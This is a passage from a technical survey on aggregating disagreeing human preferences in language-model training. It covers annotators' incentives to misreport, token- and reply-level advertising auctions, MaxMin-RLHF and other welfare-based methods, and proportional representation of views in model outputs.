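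This works if annotators are forecasting an outcome that is later observed, but it is poorly suited to disagreements about values. An annotator who honestly reports a minority's preference will keep missing what most customers choose, and will lose influence. The method also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who try to steer a model care about what it does. This difference affects which methods work. Hao and Duan show that when annotators want only weight, even taking the median encourages dishonesty, because everyone tries to report whatever the middle answer will be.

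### Advertisers who share one reply

Strategic reporting is easiest to imagine among companies that pay to influence a model's output. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that runs once for each token, the word or piece of a word a language model produces at each step. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single bid. The auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids.

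Suppose an airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 80% and a resort's model gives it 20%. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, the combined probability is 65%. The payment rule adapts the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The system fixes its random draw, then checks which token each possible bid from the airline would have produced. The airline pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same token, which is zero if its bid made no difference.

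The design assumes that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's true model. An advertiser can easily get a better result for a single token by misreporting its model, although Dütting and colleagues thought it implausible that misreporting could get advertisers better text. If the airline reports a model that gives "fly" a probability of 100%, a bid of about 1.3 is enough to reach the same 65%, and its expected payment falls from 0.38 to 0.21.

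Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, raise this weakness and also point out that an advertiser might pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights, only for a rival to win the token that names the airline. Ordinary VCG doesn't solve the problem, because its guarantee of honesty can fail unless it finds the best of all possible replies.

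Their mechanism, MOSAIC, applies the auction to complete replies. A language model that has descriptions of the advertisers writes several candidates, and each advertiser reports a value $r_i(y)$ for each candidate $y$. MOSAIC then picks a reply at random, with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary chatbot, and $\tau$ sets how much closeness to that chatbot matters. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the ideal RLHF policy, with advertisers' values in place of a reward model. The payments make honesty optimal for any number of candidates.

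For example, suppose two candidate replies are equally likely without an advertiser who values one at 1 and the other at 0. With $\tau = 1$, the advertiser's report raises the probability of its favorite to 73%, and its expected payment is 0.11. In general, the expected payment is $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the reply probabilities with and without the advertiser, so advertisers pay more the further they shift those probabilities.

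In 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal distribution. The chatbot's user doesn't take part in these auctions. Soumalias and colleagues represent the user's interest only by how close the replies stay to the ordinary chatbot's, so the mechanism can't account for whether a particular user minds the advertising.

Other designs give advertisers less control over the wording. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), the auction sets only each advertisement's prominence, and a language model writes the summary. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) addresses the same problem for generated images.

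### What people know and want

The models assume different motives, and each guarantee of honesty depends on the motive being right.

| Model | What participants report | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Comparisons | A policy that does well by their own weights |
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and a group size | Expected reward minus payment |
| Hao and Duan | Probabilities | Weight in later rounds |
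| Dütting and colleagues | A bid | Output closer to their own model's |
| Soumalias and colleagues | A value for each candidate reply | Value minus payment |

These models of misreporting all assume that participants have settled preferences, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* disputes. The paper also reports that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets lean in particular directions, so a slant in the labels is weak evidence that anyone is trying to steer the trained model.

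To steer the model by misreporting, annotators also need knowledge that contractors seldom have. In the 60/40 example, the majority has to know that B is A's main rival, that refusals will appear in the comparisons and that the training rewards average win rates. In a team of 40 annotators, at least nine of the 24 who prefer A would also have to misreport. A contractor who sees one pair at a time, and whose job may depend on agreeing with the researchers, has more reason to guess what the employer wants than to try to steer the model. Careless work is a separate problem, which developers can address by paying for effort and honesty.

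These studies show that people could gain by misreporting, but their experiments can't show whether real annotators do. Hao and Duan generated their annotators' preferences at random, and the advertisers in the MOSAIC tests were language models instructed to advertise. Hao and Duan mention two real parallels, users who give extreme ratings to pull an average toward their own view and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. The second parallel is doubtful, since a common explanation for the forecasters' overstatement is that viewers complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

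Extreme ratings fit the theory of strategic misreporting more closely, and organized groups have often flooded online review sites with them to raise or lower a product's score. Feedback buttons and public leaderboards are open to similar campaigns. People who join a public consultation because they care about the result have a stronger motive to misreport than a contractor paid by the hour, and they are more likely to know how the organizers will count their answers.

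## Training experiments that weigh the welfare of several groups

Average utility is only one way to summarize how well a policy serves people who disagree. Suppose response X gives 60% of people a utility of 1 and the other 40% a utility of 0.1, while response Y gives everyone 0.6. X has the higher average (0.64 versus 0.60), but many people would choose Y because it leaves nobody badly off. Several research teams have built this concern for the worst-off into training.

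### Average, Nash and worst-off welfare

Worst-off welfare, also called egalitarian welfare, is the lowest utility that anyone receives. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's utilities together. Researchers often convert the product to a geometric mean, which puts it on the same scale as the average. The power mean joins all three formulas:

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad u_i > 0.$$

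The power mean of utilities equals the average when $p = 1$, approaches Nash welfare as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the lowest utility as $p$ falls toward $-\infty$. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this family of welfare measures to judge voting rules by the welfare they are expected to produce.

| $p$ | Name | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0 | Nash | 0.40 | 0.60 |
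| −1 | – | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| $-\infty$ | Worst-off | 0.10 | 0.60 |

X wins only if $p$ is above about 0.81. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to people who are badly off. When $p = 1$, a small gain for someone at 0.1 counts as much as the same gain for someone at 1. It counts 10 times as much when $p = 0$ and 100 times as much when $p = -1$.

The choice of scale can also change which response wins:

| Change to the utilities | Average | Nash | Worst-off |
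|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to everyone's | Same winner | Winner can change | Same winner |
| Add an amount to one group's only | Same winner | Winner can change | Winner can change |
| Multiply one group's by a positive number | Winner can change | Same winner | Winner can change |

For example, adding 3 to everyone's utilities makes X the Nash winner, by 3.61 to 3.60. Nash welfare therefore needs a meaningful zero. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the full power-mean family as available only when people's utilities are comparable on a scale with a fixed zero. Reward models don't supply a fixed zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

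### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with what it calls an impossibility result for training on a single reward. Suppose a group making up 80% of annotators picks A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick A 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of comparisons, which is 16 points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

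With two groups, the pooled rate differs from group $u$'s rate by $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, where $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two groups' rates and $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the reward parameters $\phi^*$ fitted to the pooled data must then differ from the group's own parameters $\phi_u^*$ by at least

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

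where $D$ limits the size of the features. They conclude that a small group with distinctive preferences loses the most compared with a policy trained for it alone. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this. If two groups want different things, no single policy can match both of their ideal policies, and that includes the policy from MaxMin-RLHF.

The method first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its assigned annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The dataset has to record who made each choice, and the developer has to set the number of groups in advance.

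The policy then trains on

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, regardless of its size, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. The researchers created a majority (80%) that preferred positive reviews and a minority (20%) that preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups at once.

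The second test used Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The researchers built three pairs of groups with different instructions about what to prefer. The sorting step placed every annotator in the correct group after four rounds. The researchers also measured how well a single reward model predicted the choices of one pair of groups as the mix of annotators changed. With equal numbers, it predicted 66.8% of group A's choices and 70.4% of group B's. When group A was ten times as large as group B, accuracy rose to 71.6% for A and fell to 42.0% for B, which is worse than guessing.

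GPT-4 then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, using each group's preferences. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, A twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, A six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
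| Single reward, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The gap of almost 12 points for group B between the first and last rows overstates the benefit of the max-min objective. The sorting step used equal numbers from each group, so the fairest comparison is between the last row and the second, which differ by 4.3 points for B and 1.4 for A. Chance could explain those differences, because the sampling error of a single win rate is about 7 points with 50 prompts. The results are better evidence that pooling harms an outnumbered group than that the max-min objective helps.

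The objective also compares rewards that have no common zero point. Suppose group 1's reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0, while group 2's scores A at 0 and B at 1. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A a third of the time, and both groups get an average reward of 0.67. Group 1's scores would fit its comparisons equally well with 1 added to both, but the max-min policy would then always give B. A developer has to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can determine which group counts as worst off.

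### Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied a similar idea to DPO, which has no separate reward models. Their method looks for the policy whose highest loss on any group is as low as possible:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a comparison, raises the weight of the group that supplied it by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the policy in proportion to that group's weight. A correction for group size keeps a group from falling behind merely because it supplied fewer comparisons.

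Each prompt includes the user's group, so the model can learn to answer people from different countries differently, and the method doesn't have to find one answer for groups that disagree. It mainly keeps training from neglecting groups whose preferences are harder to learn.

In simulations with two artificial groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. It also did better than weighting groups only by size when the groups differed in their patterns of responses. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. On average over five runs, a variant of the method with a squared loss reduced the worst country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two worst-performing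 countries, which were already behind before preference training.

The survey answers came from real people, but the researchers labeled each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Minority views within a country therefore had no influence, however many people held them.

A high loss also doesn't always mean that a model serves a group badly. If a group splits 50/50 on every comparison, no model can reduce its average loss below 0.69, whereas the loss for a group that splits 90/10 can fall to 0.33. The worst-group objective would keep focusing on the divided group even after its loss could fall no further, and would not push the other group's loss below 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case goal can lower average performance, and they suggest a version that balances the two. They also found that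 the worst-case goal has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

### Learning a reward for each party

Both of these methods need enough data from each group. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, studied how to share data between parties without merging their preferences. A party can be a person or a stakeholder group, and the dataset records which party made each comparison. Each party has its own reward weights, but all the weights lie in a shared space with only $r$ dimensions, far fewer than the $d$ features of a response. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the error in a party's estimated reward is at most a constant times

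$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared space, which the parties split among themselves.

The algorithm then calculates the lowest welfare consistent with the data for each policy and picks the policy for which this value is highest. Zhong and colleagues proved that the results improve with more data at the same rate for average, Nash and worst-off welfare, so a developer can choose among the formulas on ethical grounds. They add a constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy. They also assume that people give honest feedback, although Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that people can gain by misreporting their preferences to methods of this kind.

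The main example has two equally large parties. One values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the other has the reverse values. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so they can't identify B as a compromise. With separate rewards, maximizing either Nash or worst-off welfare selects B, but only if the policy must always give the same response. A coin toss between A and C also gives each party an expected reward of 0.5, so it scores the same as B under all three formulas.

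In a simulation with 24 parties and nine possible responses, learning the parties' rewards jointly produced higher Nash welfare than learning each party's reward alone or pooling all the parties. The pooled methods still produced lower Nash welfare when given more data. The parties formed three clusters with different preferences, and the simulated rewards had the shared structure that the method assumes, so the simulation didn't test how well the method works without that structure.

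*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses a similar shared structure to train either a separate model for each person or a single model for everyone. With 1,000 people, 4,096 features and 10 shared dimensions, this structure reduces the number of values a developer must estimate from 4.1 million to about 51,000. The paper also considers training one model for each cluster of people. More clusters mean a closer fit to each person's preferences but less data for each model.

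To train a single model, the paper combines the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with a different family of formulas:

$$A_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This also runs from the average, as $\alpha$ approaches 0, to the worst-off, as $\alpha$ falls toward $-\infty$. With $\alpha = -1$, it scores X at 0.54 and Y at 0.60. Adding 3 to everyone's rewards changes the Nash winner, but here it leaves Y ahead by the same margin. Subtracting 3 from only the majority's rewards, however, makes X win, so a developer still has to choose a zero for each group. The unit of measurement also matters, since dividing every original reward by 5 makes X win, by 0.124 to 0.120.

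The paper also proposes asking annotators for a probability for each answer, instead of inferring a reward from their choices. Suppose one annotator gives three answers 60%, 35% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. Averaging produces 32.5%, 35% and 32.5%. Taking the lowest figure for each answer and rescaling to add up to 100% gives the middle answer 78%. The paper proves that, under a standard model of choice, a family of pooling rules between these two is equivalent to its reward formulas.

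Later research has addressed practical problems with training on several rewards. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Xiong and Singh that reduces the computation needed to optimize these formulas. They also cite a 2025 finding by Xiao and colleagues that the KL penalty can lead to "preference collapse", in which a policy largely ignores minority preferences even when the reward model captures them.

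### Ranking policies instead of comparing rewards

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing people's reward scales. For each person, it calculates the fraction of all possible policies that the person would rank below a given policy. Changing the zero or unit of someone's rewards doesn't affect this fraction.

The calculation represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All such policies form a shape with flat sides, and the percentile is a fraction of the shape's volume. A developer can then apply familiar voting rules. The Borda version picks the policy with the highest total percentile, and the max-quantile rule picks the one whose lowest percentile is as high as possible.

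Alamdari and colleagues proved that some policy always gives everyone a percentile of at least $1/e$, or about 37%. For example, if three people each object to a different one of three actions, the best policy takes each action a third of the time, and each person prefers it to 44% of the alternatives. As the numbers of people and actions grow together, this figure falls toward 37%. (The published example gives each person a different favorite action instead. That case allows 56% with three people, so it doesn't show that 37% is the limit.)

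The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random number. They then rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the Gini index, which is lower when results are more equal, and Nash welfare, for which higher is better.

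| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The average and worst-off rules used the randomly scaled rewards, while the evaluation used the rescaled ones. The table therefore shows how much arbitrary scales can worsen the results of those two rules. It doesn't show that volumes are the best remedy, because the comparison leaves out a simpler one, which is to rescale each person's rewards to a range of 0 to 1 before averaging them or taking the lowest.

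Ignoring scale also discards differences in how much people have at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the max-quantile rule would show the information half the time, regardless of how much it helps low-income students. With a language model, percentiles would also barely distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one, because most possible distributions over strings of text produce gibberish and almost any sensible policy would rank near the top for everyone.

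### Learning the formula from past decisions

A developer who can't decide on a welfare formula could try to infer one from the decisions of somebody they trust. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this decision maker uses a power mean with exponent $p$ and a weight for each person. Its method estimates $p$ and the weights from pairs of options, everyone's utilities for them, and the decision maker's choices. With $d$ people, the number of choices needed grows in proportion to $\log d$ if the weights are known and to $d\log d$ if they aren't.

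The test used a charity that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated the utilities of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organizations. Pardeshi and colleagues generated decisions from chosen values of $p$ and random weights, then checked whether the method could recover both. Recovery improved with more data and less noise, but estimates of $p$ varied more when the data contained only choices between options and the true $p$ was negative. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative $p$ has little effect on how well the formula fits the data.

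In the example with X and Y, if a decision maker who weights everyone equally chooses Y, we learn only that $p$ is below 0.81, which is consistent with both Nash and worst-off welfare. If the weights are unknown, we learn even less, because someone who maximizes a weighted average would also choose Y if they raised the minority's total weight from 40% to 45%. Past decisions can reflect favoritism as well as principles of fairness, and a model trained to imitate them would copy both.

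### How the groups are drawn

The definition of a group can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the people choosing between X and Y live in several regions, each with the same 60/40 split. Every region then averages 0.64 under X and 0.60 under Y, so a rule that protects the worst-off region selects X. If the developer groups people by preference instead, the same rule selects Y, because the worst-off group gets only 0.1 from X. Grouping people by country, age or another easily recorded category can therefore hide a badly served minority.

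When each group counts equally, the way people are divided into groups also affects the average. X averages 0.55 and loses to Y if the 60% and the 40% are two parties, but it averages 0.70 and wins if the majority is split into two parties with identical preferences. Zhong and colleagues assume the parties and their weights are chosen before training, so their guarantees don't help a developer make those choices.

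Very small groups create the opposite problem for worst-off welfare. A response that gives 99% of people a utility of 1 and the other 1% a utility of 0.59 would lose to Y. If the 1% group results from a sorting error or a few careless annotators, that mistake determines the policy. A minimum group size would reduce this risk, but real minorities below the limit would lose their protection.

The experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the researchers defined the groups themselves and evaluated the trained policies with rewards, losses or AI judges, not ratings from group members. GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Tulu2-7B are also far less capable than current models, so the size of their gains is a poor guide to what a developer could expect today. The coffee test by Brodkey and colleagues measured welfare by people's own ratings, but with only four options.

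## Proportional representation of views in model behavior

Under proportional representation, a view held by 40% of people should have about 40% of the influence on what a model does. Majority rule can leave a group of 49% with no influence, while maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group protects a group of 1% as much as a group of 40%.

### Justified representation

Proportional representation is easiest to define for committees. Suppose $n$ people are electing a committee with $k$ seats, and each person lists the candidates they approve of. A group of at least $n/k$ people is large enough to deserve a seat. If everyone in such a group approves of the same candidate, then justified representation, a condition that Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires the committee to include a candidate whom at least one member of the group approves of.

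For example, a developer might choose five answers to show together for the question about the risky hobby. Of 100 annotators, 60 approve only of five versions of the full answer, and 40 approve only of two versions of the answer with warnings. The five most popular answers are all full answers. Justified representation requires at least one answer with warnings, because 40 people are more than $100/5 = 20$. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) describes a stronger condition, under which a group that is large enough for $\ell$ seats and agrees on $\ell$ candidates must get at least $\ell$ candidates its members approve of. The developer must then show three full answers and two with warnings. Organizers of public consultations can choose sets of statements in the same way.

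Lederer extends the idea to rankings. If 51% of people hold one ranking and 49% hold its reverse, most standard rules return the first. Lederer's rule puts the Borda winner in first place, reduces the weight of each ranking according to how much it contributed to that win, and repeats this for the next place. A ranking held by 10% of people then agrees with the result on at least 10% of all pairs, rounded down to a whole number. This could suit a leaderboard, but it would have little effect on a policy trained with a weak KL penalty, because such a policy produces almost only the top response.

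### Three things a developer can divide

A language model has no seats to allocate, so a developer has to decide what to divide among views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism that roughly match the options. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, as a list or combined in one reply. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model reflects a particular perspective on request.

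| What the developer divides | Result if 60% favor A and 40% favor B | Nearest kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Places on a slate of five answers | Three versions of A and two of B | Overton |
| The probabilities of one policy | A in 60% of replies, B in 40% | Distributional |
| Users, among several models | 60% of users get a model that answers A, 40% one that answers B | Steerable |

Only distributional pluralism is proportional by definition. An Overton-pluralistic model includes a reasonable view whether 5% or 60% of people hold it, while a proportional slate of five guarantees a place only to groups of at least 20%. Any claim of proportionality also needs a reference population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models judged against a whole population from those judged against a country, a region or a subgroup.

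### Preference collapse

Current training often makes models represent views less proportionally. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the Borda count favors widely acceptable responses over polarizing ones, so a view that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose starts at a disadvantage. Policy training with a weak KL penalty can then enlarge small differences in score until minority views almost disappear, an effect called preference collapse.

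As Xiao, Li and colleagues showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), the penalty itself can also cause collapse, because it passes on the reference model's leanings. With two responses and a penalty weight of 1, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\; p(A \succ B).$$

If 60% of people prefer A but the reference model produces it only 1% of the time, the trained policy produces it 1.5% of the time. In tests with two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often made one of two sampled responses far more likely than the other, while the reward model scored them more evenly. These tests are weak evidence about views, because a response's probability falls with every added word, so a short and a long statement of the same opinion can have vastly different probabilities.

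Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. If annotators split 60/40 between two responses, the policy produces them in the same proportions. To avoid rewarding gibberish, the researchers applied the bonus only to responses that the reference model finds likely enough. This reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. However, the policy matches the fitted scores, which may not reflect how many people prefer each response. In the 60/40 profile with three responses, it would still produce B most often, although 60% of annotators rank A first.

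Surveys offer more direct evidence about views. Sorensen and colleagues gave models an international opinion survey before and after post-training and compared their answers with people's. The distance from Americans' answers, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It grew in nearly every other comparison too. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that some energy topics appeared almost 50 times as often in answers about climate policy after post-training, while social, political and alternative economic proposals became rare.

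Preference training may not be the main reason models' responses lack variety. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts at successive stages of training. The responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, and later preference training made them only slightly more so. They also gave a base model one training example that called time a sandwich. The model didn't adopt the image, and 48% of its metaphors still described time as a river. These tests concern creative variety more than contested opinions, but they suggest that a fairer voting rule wouldn't restore all the lost range. Making word choice more random wouldn't restore it either. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that this adds incoherence faster than novelty.

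In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, in everyday dilemmas with one answer for each side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions. They also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Extra training on identification alone restored much of their ability to answer from that side. Real training pipelines mix many goals, so the effect in deployed models may be smaller.

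Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target for how often each view should appear, then maximize reward while staying close to that target. Within each view, the policy still favors the highest-scoring responses. The developer needs some basis for choosing the target.

### Population-proportional alignment

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* derives such a target from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them. It treats everyone with the same favorite response as a group and looks for a method with four properties:

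- **Monotonicity:** raising a response in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy produces it at least as often.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the share of people who rank it first. The fraction $\alpha$ can depend on the profile but must be above zero, and $\alpha = 1$ means exact proportionality.
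- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting, a group can't push its favorite's probability above a limit that rises with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group includes everyone.

Drawing an annotator at random and using that person's favorite would satisfy all four, with $\alpha = 1$. Comparisons don't reveal favorites, but they do limit how many people can share one. Anyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to every rival, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its worst pairwise result:

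$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y}\, p(y \succ z).$$

In the 60/40 profile, these limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, as the true shares must, so each share equals its limit. The method sets

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)},$$

which gives A 60% and B 40%. Unlike a maximal lottery, it is also exact for the 45/35/20 cycle.

Exactness isn't always possible, because different populations can produce identical comparisons:

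| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y over Z | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Y over X over Z | 1/3 | – |
| Z over X over Y | 1/3 | – |
| Z over Y over X | – | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z. The limits for X, Y and Z are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy gives X 50% of the replies and Y and Z 25% each. Every group gets at least three-quarters of its proportional share, but in Population 2 a quarter of the replies are Y, which is nobody's favorite.

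The problem gets worse as the number of responses grows. If every pair among $M$ responses splits evenly, one response could still be the favorite of half the population and the last choice of the other half. No method can identify that response from the comparisons, so none can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$, which is 2% for 100 responses.

Near-copies of a response create a further difficulty for language models. Suppose the 60/40 profile contains two versions of A, and people are evenly split between them. Each version has a limit of 0.5 and B's limit is still 0.4, so the combined share of full answers rises from 60% to 71%. With ten versions it reaches 93%. To avoid this, a developer would first have to sort responses by the view they express.

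The method reduces the incentive to misreport preferences. Neither group in the original 60/40 profile can raise its favorite's probability by misreporting, although the majority could under reward training. In general, a group with share $w$ can't raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$.

No method with this kind of proportionality can also guarantee that a Condorcet winner takes all the probability. The researchers therefore added a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares toward the majority's choice. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. RLHF and NLHF each won about 77% of votes against a random movie but gave some movies none of their due share. The proportional policy won only 60% but gave every movie at least 49% of its due share.

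Results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear. The researchers simulated two groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, who wanted different styles of answer. The worse-represented group got 50% of its due share, compared with 38% under DPO. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%. In theory, representation is exactly proportional when there are only two options, so most of the shortfall must come from training the network and measuring its output.

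### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model $r_j$ a weight $c_j$ and add up the weights of those that score $y$ above $z$:

$$\hat p(y \succ z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big].$$

The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this total matches the share of annotators who prefer $y$. In the 60/40 profile, two reward models are enough, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The developer then trains a policy on each reward model and can show the policies' answers together, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

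A small set of reward models can represent a large population. If $k$ annotators drawn at random each supplied a reward model, the average squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five models would keep the typical error to 10 percentage points or less, regardless of the population's size. But developers never see anyone's complete preferences, and the researchers proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for one prompt.

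They instead build the set one reward model at a time, training each on the errors that remain. This needs several judgments of every comparison but no record of who made them. On four datasets, one of them with simulated annotators, sets of two to four models predicted vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one response could. Such a model is easy to beat when people are closely divided. Two equally weighted models with opposite rankings would also beat it on any pair where the majority is below 75%. The researchers checked that the models in a set ranked new responses differently, but they didn't train a policy on each.

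Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee proportional first choices. A set of policies matching either Population 1 or Population 2 above would be perfectly calibrated for the other, yet a policy drawn at random would produce X a third of the time from one set and two-thirds of the time from the other. Asking people for their favorite among several responses would distinguish the two populations.

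### Harmful views, facts and personalization

If 10% of people believe a myth about vaccines, a strictly proportional model repeats it in a tenth of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting proportionality to reasonable answers. But they count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular myth could qualify. To exclude such myths, evidence has to take priority over agreement.

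Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and keep the set roughly calibrated. This guards against extreme views, but because it filters by popularity, it could discard views that are correct but unpopular and keep common mistakes. The guarantee is also weak for divided populations. In one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, and at that level the theorem would allow outliers to hold more than half the total weight.

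Sampling answers in proportion to users' views serves individuals poorly, even on matters of taste. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a policy that always answers A satisfies 60% of them. A proportional policy satisfies only 52% on average, because it often gives people the other group's answer. Defenders of proportionality can reply that it matters across conversations, because a model that millions of people consult affects which views the public encounters. Their case is clearest for creative work and for simulating a population's survey answers, and weakest for factual questions and for customer service, where users need consistent replies.

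Personalization, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes as steerable pluralism, could give all of these users the answer they want. But it requires information about each user, and guesses based on broad categories such as nationality can become stereotypes. Halpern and colleagues also warn of echo chambers and polarization, which is one reason they prefer a small set of reward models to one per person, although a user who always picks the same model would still get only one perspective.

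A model that presents several views in one reply doesn't need to choose one at random or sort users. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. The replies are longer, and they create false balance if they give a fringe view as much space as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating in the reply how much support each view has.

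## Studies of annotators as sources of evidence, and of paying them to be truthful

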